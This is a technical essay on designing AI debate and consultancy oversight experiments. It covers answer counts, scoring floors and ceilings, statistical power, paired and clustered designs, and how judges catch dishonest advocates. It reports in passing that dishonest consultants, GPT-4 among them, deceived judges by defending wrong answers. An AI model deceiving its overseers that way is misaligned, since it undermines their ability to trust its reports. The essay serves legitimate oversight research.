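An experimenter with a four-option result may want to know what it would be with two options. Estimating that requires an assumption about how judges would choose after two options are removed. Suppose the experimenter plans to keep A and B, and judges choose among the four options as follows.

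| Option | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% |
| B | 40% |
| C | 10% |
| D | 10% |

The guessing model behind the correction above assumes that a judge either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options, and that removing options does not change how many judges know. With four-option accuracy at 40%, the share of judges who know, *k*, is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20. With two answers, that 20% are right and the other 80% are right half the time, so accuracy is 60%.

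The proportional choice model assumes that removing C and D doesn't change the ratio of judges choosing A to judges choosing B. Equal numbers of judges chose A and B, so the model predicts 50% on the pair.

The ten-point difference arises because judges chose B more often than the guessing model predicts. If judges who didn't know the answer guessed at random, each wrong option would get 20%, but B gets 40% and the others get 10% each. The model therefore doesn't fit these judges, and its prediction of 60% is also hard to believe. If everyone who chose A or B with four options would choose it again with two, only the 20% who chose C or D would have to switch, so accuracy on the pair would be between 40% and 60%. It would reach 60% only if all of them switched to the correct answer.

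The guessing model also predicts the same accuracy whichever distractor the experimenter keeps. Under proportional choice, the predicted accuracy is 50% if the experimenter keeps B, 80% if they keep C, and 70% on average if they keep a random distractor. When one distractor attracts far more judges than the others, as B does here, proportional choice is the better first estimate.

Proportional choice can also fail. If C says almost the same thing as B, most of the judges who chose C will move to B. If all of them do, and those who chose D split evenly, accuracy on the pair is 45%. Proportional choice also has to be applied to each question separately. For example, everyone might choose the correct answer on half the questions, while on the other half, 50% of judges choose the strongest distractor and the rest choose one of the two options that will be removed. Pooling the questions gives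 50% for the correct answer and 25% for the distractor, which converts to 67%. Converting each question first gives 100% on one half and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%.

The best blind model in Pang and colleagues' paper scored 43.3% with four options, which converts to 62% with two under the guessing model. Under proportional choice, it converts to about 70% if the wrong choices are spread evenly, and to less if the strongest distractor attracts more than its share. The paper doesn't report the shares for each option, so the exact figure can't be calculated. Radhakrishnan's blind judge scored 66% to 67%, between the two estimates. It was a different and much stronger model, so this may be luck, but it suggests that a two-answer blind baseline in the sixties is not unusual for the full dataset.

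### Log scores have a floor as well

Accuracy treats a hesitant correct choice the same as a confident one. Michael and colleagues also scored their judges with the logarithm they used for debaters, less a penalty for each extra round:

score = log₂(*q*) − 0.05*t*,

where *q* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. The best possible score is 0. The logarithm rewards judges for reporting what they really believe, and the penalty discourages them from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story.

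A completely undecided judge gives each answer a probability of 1/2 and scores −1 bit when there are two answers, but gives each 1/4 and scores −2 bits when there are four. Removing two wrong options therefore gives the judge one bit of information before anyone has argued. A judge who started with four answers would have to rule out two of them with certainty to reach the same even split.

A raw log score is meaningless without the number of answers. A score of −0.89 is only 0.11 bits above the floor with two answers, but 1.11 bits above it with four. The number of answers also changes the weight of the turn penalty. With two answers, an undecided judge can gain at most one bit, so the penalty for each extra round is 5% of the possible gain. With four answers it is 2.5%, which gives judges more reason to keep going. Doubling the penalty for four answers would keep the trade-off the same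 in both formats.

Michael and colleagues' averages show how much the floor matters. The last column below adds the penalty back, assuming judges continued about as many times as there were rounds.

| Setting | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Score without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | about −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | about −0.95 |
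| AI debate | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | about −1.01 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | about −1.04 |

Only human debate scores above −1. As the authors point out, the average judge in the other three settings would have scored better by tossing a coin at the start and stopping there. The penalty accounts for part of this, but even without it the scores in those settings are close to −1, although the judges were right at least about three quarters of the time.

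The reason is overconfidence. A judge who is right 74% of the time scores −0.83 by always reporting 74%, but −1.18 by always reporting 95%, because each confident mistake loses more than four bits. Someone who always reports 95% has to be right about 78% of the time to match the coin. Michael and colleagues found that judges were overconfident in all four settings when they reported more than 90%. A log score near the floor can therefore come from a judge who has learned nothing or from one who has learned a fair amount but overstates their confidence, so accuracy is worth reporting alongside it.

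### The ceiling

The top of the scale is also lower than it looks, because some questions have disputed or wrong labels. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, how correct the official answer really was on a scale from 1 to 5. The debaters gave a 3, meaning completely arguable, 10% of the time, a 2 about 1% of the time and a 1 about 2% of the time. The authors counted each 3 as a coin toss and estimated that even an ideal judge would be right only about 92.5% of the time. (The rounded percentages give 92%.)

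With two answers, a ceiling of 92.5% leaves 42.5 points above the chance floor instead of 50. Human debate, at 84%, covers 80% of that range, compared with 68% of the range from chance to a perfect score. A high blind baseline narrows the range further. Under the same ceiling, the 60% baseline of Khan and colleagues' human judges would leave only 32.5 points, and Radhakrishnan's 67% only 25.5. In the latter case, the scores of two oversight methods have to fit into about half the range between 50% and a perfect score, so the differences between them will tend to be smaller and harder to detect.

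Khan and colleagues take both ends into account with a measure called performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the method − blind baseline)/(accuracy with the full text − blind baseline).

Khan and colleagues' model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Michael and colleagues' estimate is the same by coincidence, since it comes from debaters' opinions of the labels rather than a model's measured accuracy. With a blind baseline of 48% and debate accuracy of 75.6%, the formula gives 62%. Khan and colleagues report about 60% on their larger set of questions.

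They had no such measurement for people, so they cited the 89% that Pang and colleagues found for readers of the hard subset. They treated it as a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every untimed reader got right. Another reason to expect a higher figure is that Pang and colleagues' readers chose among four options. With only two, a reader who had wrongly picked one of the removed options would get another chance. Under the guessing model, 89.1% with four options becomes 92.7% with two.

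The ceiling could be higher still for carefully filtered questions. Michael and colleagues note that debaters may have been able to guess the intended answer even when they disagreed with it, and judges might do the same. They attributed only 13% of the mistakes in human debates to bad questions. Those mistakes lowered accuracy by about two points, while a ceiling of 92.5% would allow for a loss of 7.5 points. Khan and colleagues combined the votes of up to six human judges per debate question, weighted by confidence, and reached 95% to 98% accuracy. A ceiling of 92.5% is therefore too low for those questions, unless the combined votes exceeded it by luck. An experimenter who needs the ceiling for a new set should have some judges read the stories and answer the same two-answer questions.

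## Working out how many questions are needed

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Experimenters usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. They accept a one-in-five risk of missing a real difference, and a one-in-twenty risk of finding one where there is none. Suppose they compare two oversight methods with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each arm of the experiment (the questions that judges answer under one method) has *n* independent questions. They then need about

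*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions per arm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and their sum squared is 7.85. The square brackets hold the noise in right-or-wrong answers, which is greatest when accuracy is 50%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting half the difference takes about four times as many questions.

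### Two answers against four

Suppose a new protocol raises the share of questions to which judges know the answer from 40% to 60%, and judges guess at random on the rest. With two answers, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and the experiment needs

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 291 questions per arm.

With four answers, accuracy rises from 55% to 70%, and it needs

7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.21) / 0.15² ≈ 160 questions per arm.

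The four-option scores are noisier because they are closer to 50%, but the larger gain outweighs the extra noise. The gain is larger because lucky guesses hide only a quarter of the improvement in knowledge when there are four options, compared with half when there are two.

The proportional choice model, in which judges choose each option in proportion to its weight, predicts a smaller advantage. Accuracy of 70% on the pair corresponds to weights of 7 for the correct answer and 3 for the distractor. To reach 80%, the protocol has to raise the correct answer's weight to 12. If the two dropped options also have a weight of 3 each, four-option accuracy rises from 7/16 to 12/21, or from 44% to 57%. The experiment then needs about 215 questions per arm.

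Now suppose the dropped options are weak, and each starts with a weight of 0.35, a twentieth of the correct answer's. Four-option accuracy then rises from 65% to 76%, and the experiment needs about 263 questions. If nobody would ever choose the dropped options, it needs 291, the same as with two answers. The power lost by dropping two options therefore depends on how tempting they were. Most experimenters keep the strongest distractor, so the options they drop are usually weaker, and under this model the four-option experiment needs between 215 and 291 questions.

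Four options can even need more questions than two. Under proportional choice, the protocol multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 12/7 in both formats, and a change in odds is easiest to detect when accuracy is near 50%. Extra options help in the example because they bring accuracy down from the seventies towards 50%. But if judges start at 50% on the pair and all the distractors are equally tempting, they start at 25% with four options. The same change in odds then raises accuracy from 50% to 63% with two answers, which takes 219 questions per arm to detect, and from 25% to 36% with four, which takes 255. Under the guessing model, four options still need far fewer questions than two, so the models' predictions differ most for weak judges.

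### Cost against scarcity

A debate over four answers needs four advocates. If this doubles the cost of each question, 160 four-option questions cost as much as 320 two-option questions, and the two-option design is slightly cheaper. The table shows the cost under each assumption, and the power of an experiment limited to 200 questions, all used in both arms. The power figures ignore any benefit from reusing the questions.

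| Format and assumption | Accuracy | Questions per arm | Cost per arm, in two-answer questions | Power with 200 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 70% to 80% | 291 | 291 | 64% |
| Four, judges guess at random | 55% to 70% | 160 | 320 | 88% |
| Four, dropped options as tempting as the one kept | 44% to 57% | 215 | 430 | 77% |
| Four, dropped options weak | 65% to 76% | 263 | 526 | 69% |

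The doubling in cost per question is only a rough guess. The cost more than doubles if every advocate answers every other, but it may rise much less if a human judge's time is the main expense and the transcript stays the same length. Four options are cheaper overall if they multiply the cost per question by less than 1.82 under the guessing model, 1.35 with equally tempting distractors, or 1.11 with weak ones.

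Cost matters less when the supply of questions is limited. Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable questions for human judges, and used 144 of them in seven pilot experiments before the final test on 47. An experimenter with so few can't get the 291 questions that two answers require, and all the four-option rows have higher power. If each question goes to only one arm, leaving 100 per arm, power is 38% with two answers and 60% with four under the guessing model.

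Model judges do not remember earlier questions, and Khan and colleagues used nearly 700 with them. When that many questions are available, cost matters most, so two answers are better. Questions are scarce with human judges, which favours four answers as long as the extra options are tempting. If the advocate for a weak option concedes, the judge can rule that option out, and much of the extra statistical power is lost.

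### The comparison by Michael and colleagues

For their main comparison, Michael and colleagues report that judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a significant difference by a proportion test (p = 0.04). The test is easy to rerun from these figures, except that 84% of 154 could mean either 129 or 130 correct judgments. The consultancy figure can only mean 71.

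With 130 correct debates, judges were right in 201 of 250 sessions, or 80.4%. If both methods really had this accuracy, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√[0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)] ≈ 0.052.

The observed difference of 10.5 points is 2.03 times its standard error, which gives p = 0.043. One more wrong judgment would have left 129 correct debates and raised p to 0.059, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The reported value therefore fits 130 correct debates.

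The experiment was also small for a difference of this size. Detecting a rise from 74% to 84% with 80% power requires 257 sessions per arm. With 154 and 96 sessions, power was about 46%, so an experiment like this would miss a true ten-point difference more often than not. Only a difference of about ten points or more could be significant, so if the true difference were six points, any significant result would exaggerate it. The result is more credible now that Khan and colleagues have found a similar gap with other human judges and model debaters. Their judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

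The proportion test assumes the sessions are independent. Michael and colleagues say this is not strictly true, because they drew several questions from each story, held more than one debate on some questions, and had different participants in different settings. Their averages imply that the human debates covered only about 54 stories and 107 questions.

If sessions on the same story tended to end the same way, correctness would vary much less within a story than across the whole set. For human debates, the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, and for human consultancies it was 0.19 and 0.20. This suggests that the story did not largely decide the outcome, although the estimates are rough because each story had only two or three sessions.

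Differences between judges may matter more. The top two judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them, and the top half of judges were each right at least 90% of the time. If better judges happened to judge more debates than consultancies, debate would look better than it is. The team therefore fitted a model that allows for each judge's skill but has no term for the story. In that model, the difference between debate and consultancy was still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

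Michael and colleagues had four settings, which allow six pairwise comparisons. If all six mattered equally, p = 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The study's central question was how debate compares with consultancy when the experts are human, so testing that comparison separately is defensible, but an experimenter who wants several comparisons should plan for them. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every pairwise comparison among the models. With three planned comparisons, a cautious experimenter would test each at a third of 5%, raising the number of questions per arm from 291 to 388.

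### Using the same questions in both arms

The sample-size formula treats the two arms as unrelated. If each question appears in only one arm, 291 questions per arm requires 582 different questions. An experimenter can instead use a paired design, in which every question appears in both arms and the results are compared question by question.

Suppose judges answer the same 200 questions after a debate and after a consultancy, with these results:

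| | Right after consultancy | Wrong after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Right after debate** | 124 | 36 |
| **Wrong after debate** | 16 | 24 |

Debate scores 80% and consultancy 70% on the same 200 questions. A test that ignores the pairing gives p = 0.02. McNemar's test uses only the 52 questions on which the outcomes differ, 36 of which favor debate and 16 consultancy. It gives p = 0.008, the probability that 52 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. The test leaves out the other 148 questions because they add noise without helping to show which method is better.

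If *d* is the share of questions with different outcomes and *δ* is the difference in accuracy, a paired experiment needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

questions in total. In the example, *d* is 0.26 and *δ* is 0.10, so *n* is 197. This just fits within the 200 questions that Khan and colleagues had for human judges. If the outcomes under the two methods were unrelated, *d* would be 0.38 and *n* would be 291, which is still half of 582. With four answers, a rise from 55% to 70% and the same correlation between outcomes, *n* is 108. Pairing therefore makes either format more affordable, but it doesn't remove the advantage that four options have under the guessing model.

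The standard advice for comparing models is to pair their results question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Wang in which pairing made comparisons up to several times more powerful. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses exact McNemar tests for paired right-or-wrong outcomes.

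A model judge can answer the same question under both methods, but with human judges, different people have to answer it under each. The questions are still paired, but differences between the judges add noise. The experimenter can limit this noise by having each judge answer as many questions under one method as under the other, and by deciding at random who judges which question under which method.

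### Questions about the same story

Questions about one story are not fully independent. A confusing plot can make all of them hard, and a debater who has misread the story may argue badly on every one. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of questions per story and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes on the same story. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

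Miller's figures allow a rough estimate of *ρ*. RACE-H has 3,498 multiple-choice reading questions on 1,045 passages, about 3.3 per passage. Miller found that the standard error was 1.10 times as large when the calculation accounted for shared passages. The design effect is the square of this ratio, 1.21, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.09.

If every story in Khan and colleagues' 400-question set supplied the maximum of five questions and *ρ* were 0.09, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.09 = 1.36, and the set would be equivalent to about 294 independent questions. That is barely more than the 291 needed to detect a rise from 70% to 80% without pairing. With five questions per story, an experimenter would have to prepare 396 to reach the equivalent of 291.

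The correction can be much larger. For DROP, a reading dataset with about 16 questions per passage, Miller's ratio was 3.05, so the design effect was about 9 and the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. QuALITY experiments use far fewer questions per story, so their correction should be closer to RACE-H's. But Miller's models could read the passages, and in a hidden-passage experiment *ρ* also depends on the debaters. The variances that Michael and colleagues report suggest that *ρ* was at most about 0.05 in their sessions.

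If both methods use the same stories, much of this problem cancels, because a hard story lowers both scores. How much a method helps still varies from one story to the next. Miller's formula for this case applies the same clustering correction to the differences between the two scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models, which would suit an experiment with debate, consultancy and a blind baseline. Its method assumes that results for questions on the same passage are equally correlated throughout the dataset, while Miller's formula also works when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't.

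Resampling is a simpler alternative. When a QuALITY experiment has several questions per story, the experimenter draws whole stories from the experiment at random, with replacement, recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. *Knowledge After Collapse* does this 10,000 times, but draws whole questions because it has several observations for each question.

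Experimenters often skip these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A standard error that is half its proper size makes a sample look four times as large as it is.

### Repeated judgments

In their final test with people, Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments from 21 judges on 47 questions. They tested two versions each of debate and consultancy, one in which the judge could ask the models questions and one in which the judge only read a finished transcript. Each question received between four and eight judgments under each of these four protocols. The difference between debate and consultancy was significant both with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and with judges who could ask questions (p = 0.048).

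These judgments contain much more information than 47 single answers, but less than 953 answers to different questions. The design effect applies here too, with *m* as the number of judgments per question. Suppose debate and consultancy have about 240 judgments each, five per question, with accuracies of 88% and 78%. Treating all the judgments as independent gives p = 0.004. If judgments of the same question correlate at 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and p rises to about 0.03. Comparing the two methods question by question would recover some of the lost precision.

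With 47 questions and a correlation of 0.2 between judgments of the same question, adding judges can never provide more information than 47/0.2 = 235 independent judgments would. A very large panel would show precisely how well the protocol works on those 47 questions, but not how well it would work on others. Pooling several judges' votes would change nothing if judges of the same question always agreed. It raised accuracy so much that the true correlation was evidently well below 1.

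Miller shows how repetition changes the sample size. The noise in a paired comparison has one part that comes from the choice of questions and another that comes from randomness in the answers. Answering each question *K* times divides the second part by *K* and leaves the first part as it was. In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, and their underlying scores on a question correlate at 0.5. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that the experiment can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Both figures are slightly too high, because Miller uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated correlation gives 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

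Running the judge several times on one debate transcript averages out the judge's randomness, but averaging out a debater's lucky choice of quotation requires new debates. If the judge is a model that answers without first writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the probability it gives to the correct answer, which removes the randomness of its choice without any repetition. Setting the model to always pick its most likely answer is not a good substitute. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variance between questions, because a 51% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 49% chance becomes 0%.

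Judging each question with the answers in both orders also doubles the number of judgments without adding questions. Khan and colleagues ran their model judges on every transcript twice, once in each order, because models can favour an answer for its position. Kenton and colleagues also presented most of their questions in both orders, and they averaged the two results for each question before calculating error bars. With 128 questions per task and 75% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7.5 points. Treating the two orders as 256 independent judgments would shrink it to ±5.3 points and overstate the precision.

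Swapping reduces the noise a little. If the results for the two orders correlate at 0.8, averaging them narrows the interval from ±7.5 to ±7.1 points. Kenton and colleagues found a minor reduction in variance and no significant change in accuracy, even though they generated a new debate for the reversed order. They concluded that randomising the order is enough. An experimenter who has enough questions would learn much more from judging 256 different questions once each.

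Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task, which is few for a comparison on a single task. Without pairing, an experiment of that size can detect a rise in accuracy from 70% only if accuracy reaches about 84.5%. But they mostly compared protocols across groups of tasks, and the three tasks with a hidden text had 384 questions in total.

### Lessons from exams and perception experiments

Exam designers have long studied how many options a question should have. Their main aim is to rank examinees reliably, so that the same people would do well on a similar test. *Test Reliability as a Function of the Number of Choices Per Item* (1950) explains that, in theory, fewer choices make a test less reliable but might make room for more questions in the same time.

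*Optimal Number of Choices Per Item* (Lord, 1976) compared four ways to calculate the best number of options per question. One classic argument holds the total number of options on a test fixed and looks for the number per question that allows the most patterns of answers. Twelve options make six two-option questions with 2⁶ = 64 patterns, four three-option questions with 3⁴ = 81, or three four-option questions with 4³ = 64, so three options per question is best, and two and four tie. In a debate where every option needs an advocate, fixing the number of options also fixes the number of advocates, so this argument gives no reason to prefer four answers to two. The figures of 291 and 320 under the guessing model are also close.

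Two-option questions are clearly cheaper for judges who already know most of the answers, while for weak judges the two formats cost about the same. These figures use the guessing model and assume that a four-option question costs twice as much as a two-option one. If a protocol raises the share of known answers from 80% to 90%, the experiment needs 432 two-option questions per arm or 275 four-option questions, which cost as much as 550 two-option ones. If the share rises from 20% to 40%, it needs 354 two-option questions per arm or 171 four-option questions, which cost as much as 342 two-option ones.

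The best-known evidence from real exams is Rodriguez's *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (2005), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. On average, going from five or four options to three had little or no effect on reliability or on how well questions separated strong examinees from weak ones. Going from four to three raised the share of correct answers by about 4.4 percentage points. The guessing model predicts about the same rise if examinees know 47% of the answers. Under the same assumption, it predicts a rise of about 13 points when four options are reduced to two.

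This is partly because good distractors are hard to write. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes Rodriguez's remark about answer options that "in most cases, only three are feasible". If the third distractor in a typical exam question is weak, removing it loses little. The same is probably true of many QuALITY questions, though QuALITY's writers were paid extra for hard ones. But Rodriguez recommends two plausible distractors, and most oversight experimenters keep only one.

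*More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) gives a reason to doubt the guessing model. Students in one semester of a psychology course took five tests of 50 four-option questions, and the next semester's students took five of the same length with three-option questions. The two semesters shared 144 questions, identical except for the missing option. Students did significantly better with three options, even after a correction for guessing. If they had either known the answer or guessed at random, the correction should have removed the difference. The authors suggest that the three-option questions may have been more valid, but the difference could also have arisen because the two semesters had different students.

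Perception researchers face a similar choice when they ask people to detect a faint image. Frank Jäkel and Felix Wichmann reported in 2006 that inexperienced observers did best when the image could appear in any of four places, and worst when it appeared in one of two time intervals. They estimated that the four-place method was more than 3.5 times as efficient. This advantage is far larger than any in the table above, but the methods differed in more than the number of choices, since the two-interval task also required observers to remember what they had just seen. Adding a place on a screen also takes almost no effort, while adding an answer to a debate requires another advocate and gives the judge more to read.

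## How two answers change what a judge does

A judge with two answers to choose from can pick the correct one without learning why it is correct. If the advocate for one answer turns out to be lying, the judge picks the other. With four answers, catching the same lie still leaves three to choose from.

### Ruling out an answer

The effect is easiest to calculate for consultancy. Suppose that consultants defend the correct answer half the time, that judges always believe honest consultants, and that they spot 60% of lies. With two answers, spotting a lie reveals the correct answer, so accuracy is

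½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 80%.

With four answers, a judge who spots a lie and then guesses among the other three is right a third of the time. Accuracy falls to

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 × ⅓ = 60%.

A judge who trusted every consultant would score 50% in either format. The same skill at spotting lies therefore adds 30 points with two answers and only 10 with four.

Real judges spotted lies about this often in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if honest and dishonest sessions were equally common, judges believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. The authors suggest that GPT-4 lied badly. When judges caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for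 the other answer, they had strong evidence that it was defending the wrong answer. When it was honest, they found no such evidence and could remain doubtful.

The calculation above gives a rough idea of how these judges would have done with four answers.

| Consultant | Believed when honest | Disbelieved when dishonest | Accuracy with two answers | Estimate with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 74% | 54% |
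| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 80% | 52% |

GPT-4's judges are six points ahead with two answers, but the lead disappears in the estimate for four, because more of their success came from rejecting the consultant's answer. The estimate assumes that judges who reject an answer guess blindly among the other three. This is probably too pessimistic, since a judge who gets a dishonest consultant to reveal evidence for another answer knows which one to pick. If judges could find the correct answer among those three more than about 52% of the time, GPT-4's judges would be ahead again.

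But that evidence is hard to get even when there is only one other answer to ask about. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong partly to a failure to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. For Khan and colleagues, the figure was 74%. They explain that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or there is none. With four answers, the judge would have to look for evidence on three alternatives with the same number of questions.

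Judges who tend to agree with the consultant lose some of the benefit of elimination. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. With two answers, if half the consultants are honest, a judge who agrees that often can be right at most 78% of the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people were right 51% of the time before a consultancy and 49% after it. The consultant defended each of two statements in a separate session, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 50%.

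Elimination also matters in debates. Suppose a judge catches each dishonest debater 60% of the time, independently, and guesses among the debaters who are left. Accuracy is 80% with two debaters and 54% with four. Part of the drop comes from chance accuracy falling from 50% to 25%, but the judge also closes less of the gap between chance and a perfect score, 39% instead of 60%. To close 60% of the gap with four debaters, the judge would have to catch each dishonest debater about 77% of the time. That may be possible, since each dishonest debater would face three opponents instead of one.

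Elimination can go wrong when the honest debater makes a false claim. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies heavily, but judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had caught the honest debater saying something false. Extra options would not help, since every answer left after rejecting the honest debater's would be wrong.

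A judge in a two-answer experiment can prove one answer correct by ruling out the other. This works only because the experimenter has made sure that one of them is correct, whereas in real use both may be wrong.

### How much of the story the judge sees

More advocates would probably quote more of the story. Nobody appears to have tested the guess in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* that four answers would lower absolute accuracy but increase the gain over some baselines.

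Part of the guess, that the gap would be wider with four answers, would hold even if the extra quotations were useless. Radhakrishnan's trained judge scored 77.7% with debates and the blind judge scored 67.0%, a gap of 10.7 points. Under the guessing model, judges with the same knowledge would score 66.6% and 50.5% with four answers, a gap of about 16 points. A test would therefore have to find a gap clearly wider than 16 points to show that judges had learned more from four arguments than from two.

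In the human debates reported by Michael and colleagues, the two sides together quoted 362 new characters per round, and an average debate revealed 3.5% of the story. Four debaters quoting at the same rate for the same number of rounds would reveal about 7%. Human consultancies revealed 5.8%, more than the debates did, but judges were less accurate in them. Who selects the text matters more than how much of it judges see, because a consultant can choose quotations that favor one side, with no opponent to supply the ones left out.

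In a debate with four advocates, three would choose quotations to support wrong answers, but they would also have reason to quote against each other. This might help with the most common problem Khan and colleagues found in the debates that people misjudged. In 67% of those debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen evidence poorly, and often the story contained a decisive quotation that nobody used. A third or fourth debater might have found it.

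Model debaters might not reveal twice as much, though. In Michael and colleagues' debates between copies of GPT-4, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. Longer transcripts can also confuse a weak judge. When Khan and colleagues added rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. The model judges in that study were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Extra advocates would supply more quotations and more arguments, so their overall effect is hard to predict.

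### Comparing two answers

A judge who reads a case for each answer can compare the two without deciding whether either is convincing on its own. Arnesen and colleagues tested the effect of this comparison without rebuttal. In their "double consultancy", the judge reads arguments for both answers, but neither consultant sees what the other has written. On hidden-passage QuALITY questions, this closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage in that experiment came from showing the judge both cases. The debaters were small models, and stronger ones might gain more from rebutting each other.

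Reading arguments for both answers may help mainly when the judge would otherwise trust a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered two-choice questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. The study had no hidden story, so its result is only suggestive for experiments that hide the passage from the judge.

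The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues shows in more detail how people compare two answers, although its judges could search the story. They saw the writers' arguments and rebuttals for some questions but not others, and earned a small bonus whenever they abstained. Under the first bonus scheme, abstaining paid best when a judge was less than about 60% sure. The judges were more confident than the team expected, so a second scheme raised the threshold to about 75%. The table gives the final judgments.

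| Abstaining pays below | What the judge had besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% sure | Snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% sure | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% sure | Snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

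Judges did slightly worse with arguments than without them under the first bonus scheme, and equally well under the second. Excluding abstentions, neither the arguments, the rebuttals nor the bonus scheme significantly affected accuracy. The judges had also seen each question before the rebuttals, and under the second scheme they abstained more often at that stage, 23% of the time without arguments and 26% with them.

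Judges abstained more often under the second scheme, and the arguments may have affected which answers they withheld. Without arguments, the share of correct answers fell by 8.1 points and the share of wrong ones by 3.8, so about two thirds of the additional abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. With arguments, the shares fell by 7.5 and 7.4 points, so the additional withheld answers would have been right only about half the time, no better than guessing. This suggests that the arguments helped judges notice when they did not know, but the reading is tentative because the team introduced the second scheme partway through and the questions may have differed.

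In a survey after the pilot, many judges reported using the snippets more to rule out an answer than to accept one. Several avoided abstaining, some because they disliked appearing indecisive and others because they believed their task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. A two-answer question encourages that belief, because one answer always sounds at least slightly better. The team later assured the judges that it would not disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

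The agenda behind Radhakrishnan's experiments also allows a debate to end undecided if neither side makes a complete, convincing case. An experimenter can get a similar effect by asking judges how confident they are and discarding uncertain judgments. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate judgments their human judges made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy was 94%, up from 88% across all debate judgments.

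Parrish and colleagues also read four of the stories with all the arguments, and found at least two kinds of question:

- One answer is clearly correct and the other is false. Writers defending the correct answer point to facts in the story, while their opponents have to lie or take facts out of context.
- The question asks for an interpretation, such as the mood of the story. Both answers are defensible, but one is better or more complete.

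Ruling out an answer works well when that answer is false. When both answers are defensible, there may be no lie to catch, and the judge has to decide which fits better from a small part of the text. The authors suspect that questions with two defensible answers make debate on reading comprehension especially difficult. Reducing the options to two can turn one kind of question into the other. If a story is about a funeral, a question about its mood becomes easy when the remaining distractor is "cheerful" and hard when the choice is between "mournful" and "resigned". Keeping the strongest distractor will tend to produce the harder kind.

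*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) studied questions with no agreed answer, and let the judge of a debate between two models declare a tie. Allowing ties would suit the interpretive questions too, but on a QuALITY question with an official correct answer, a tie would count as a missing answer.

### The order of the answers

A judge who can't tell which of two answers is better may choose based on their order. Khan and colleagues tested for this bias by swapping answers A and B in the same transcripts. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most biased of their model judges. GPT-4-Turbo was about as biased as people, who showed little bias except in the blind test. When the team tried to use an untuned version of GPT-4 to measure confidence, it always chose A.

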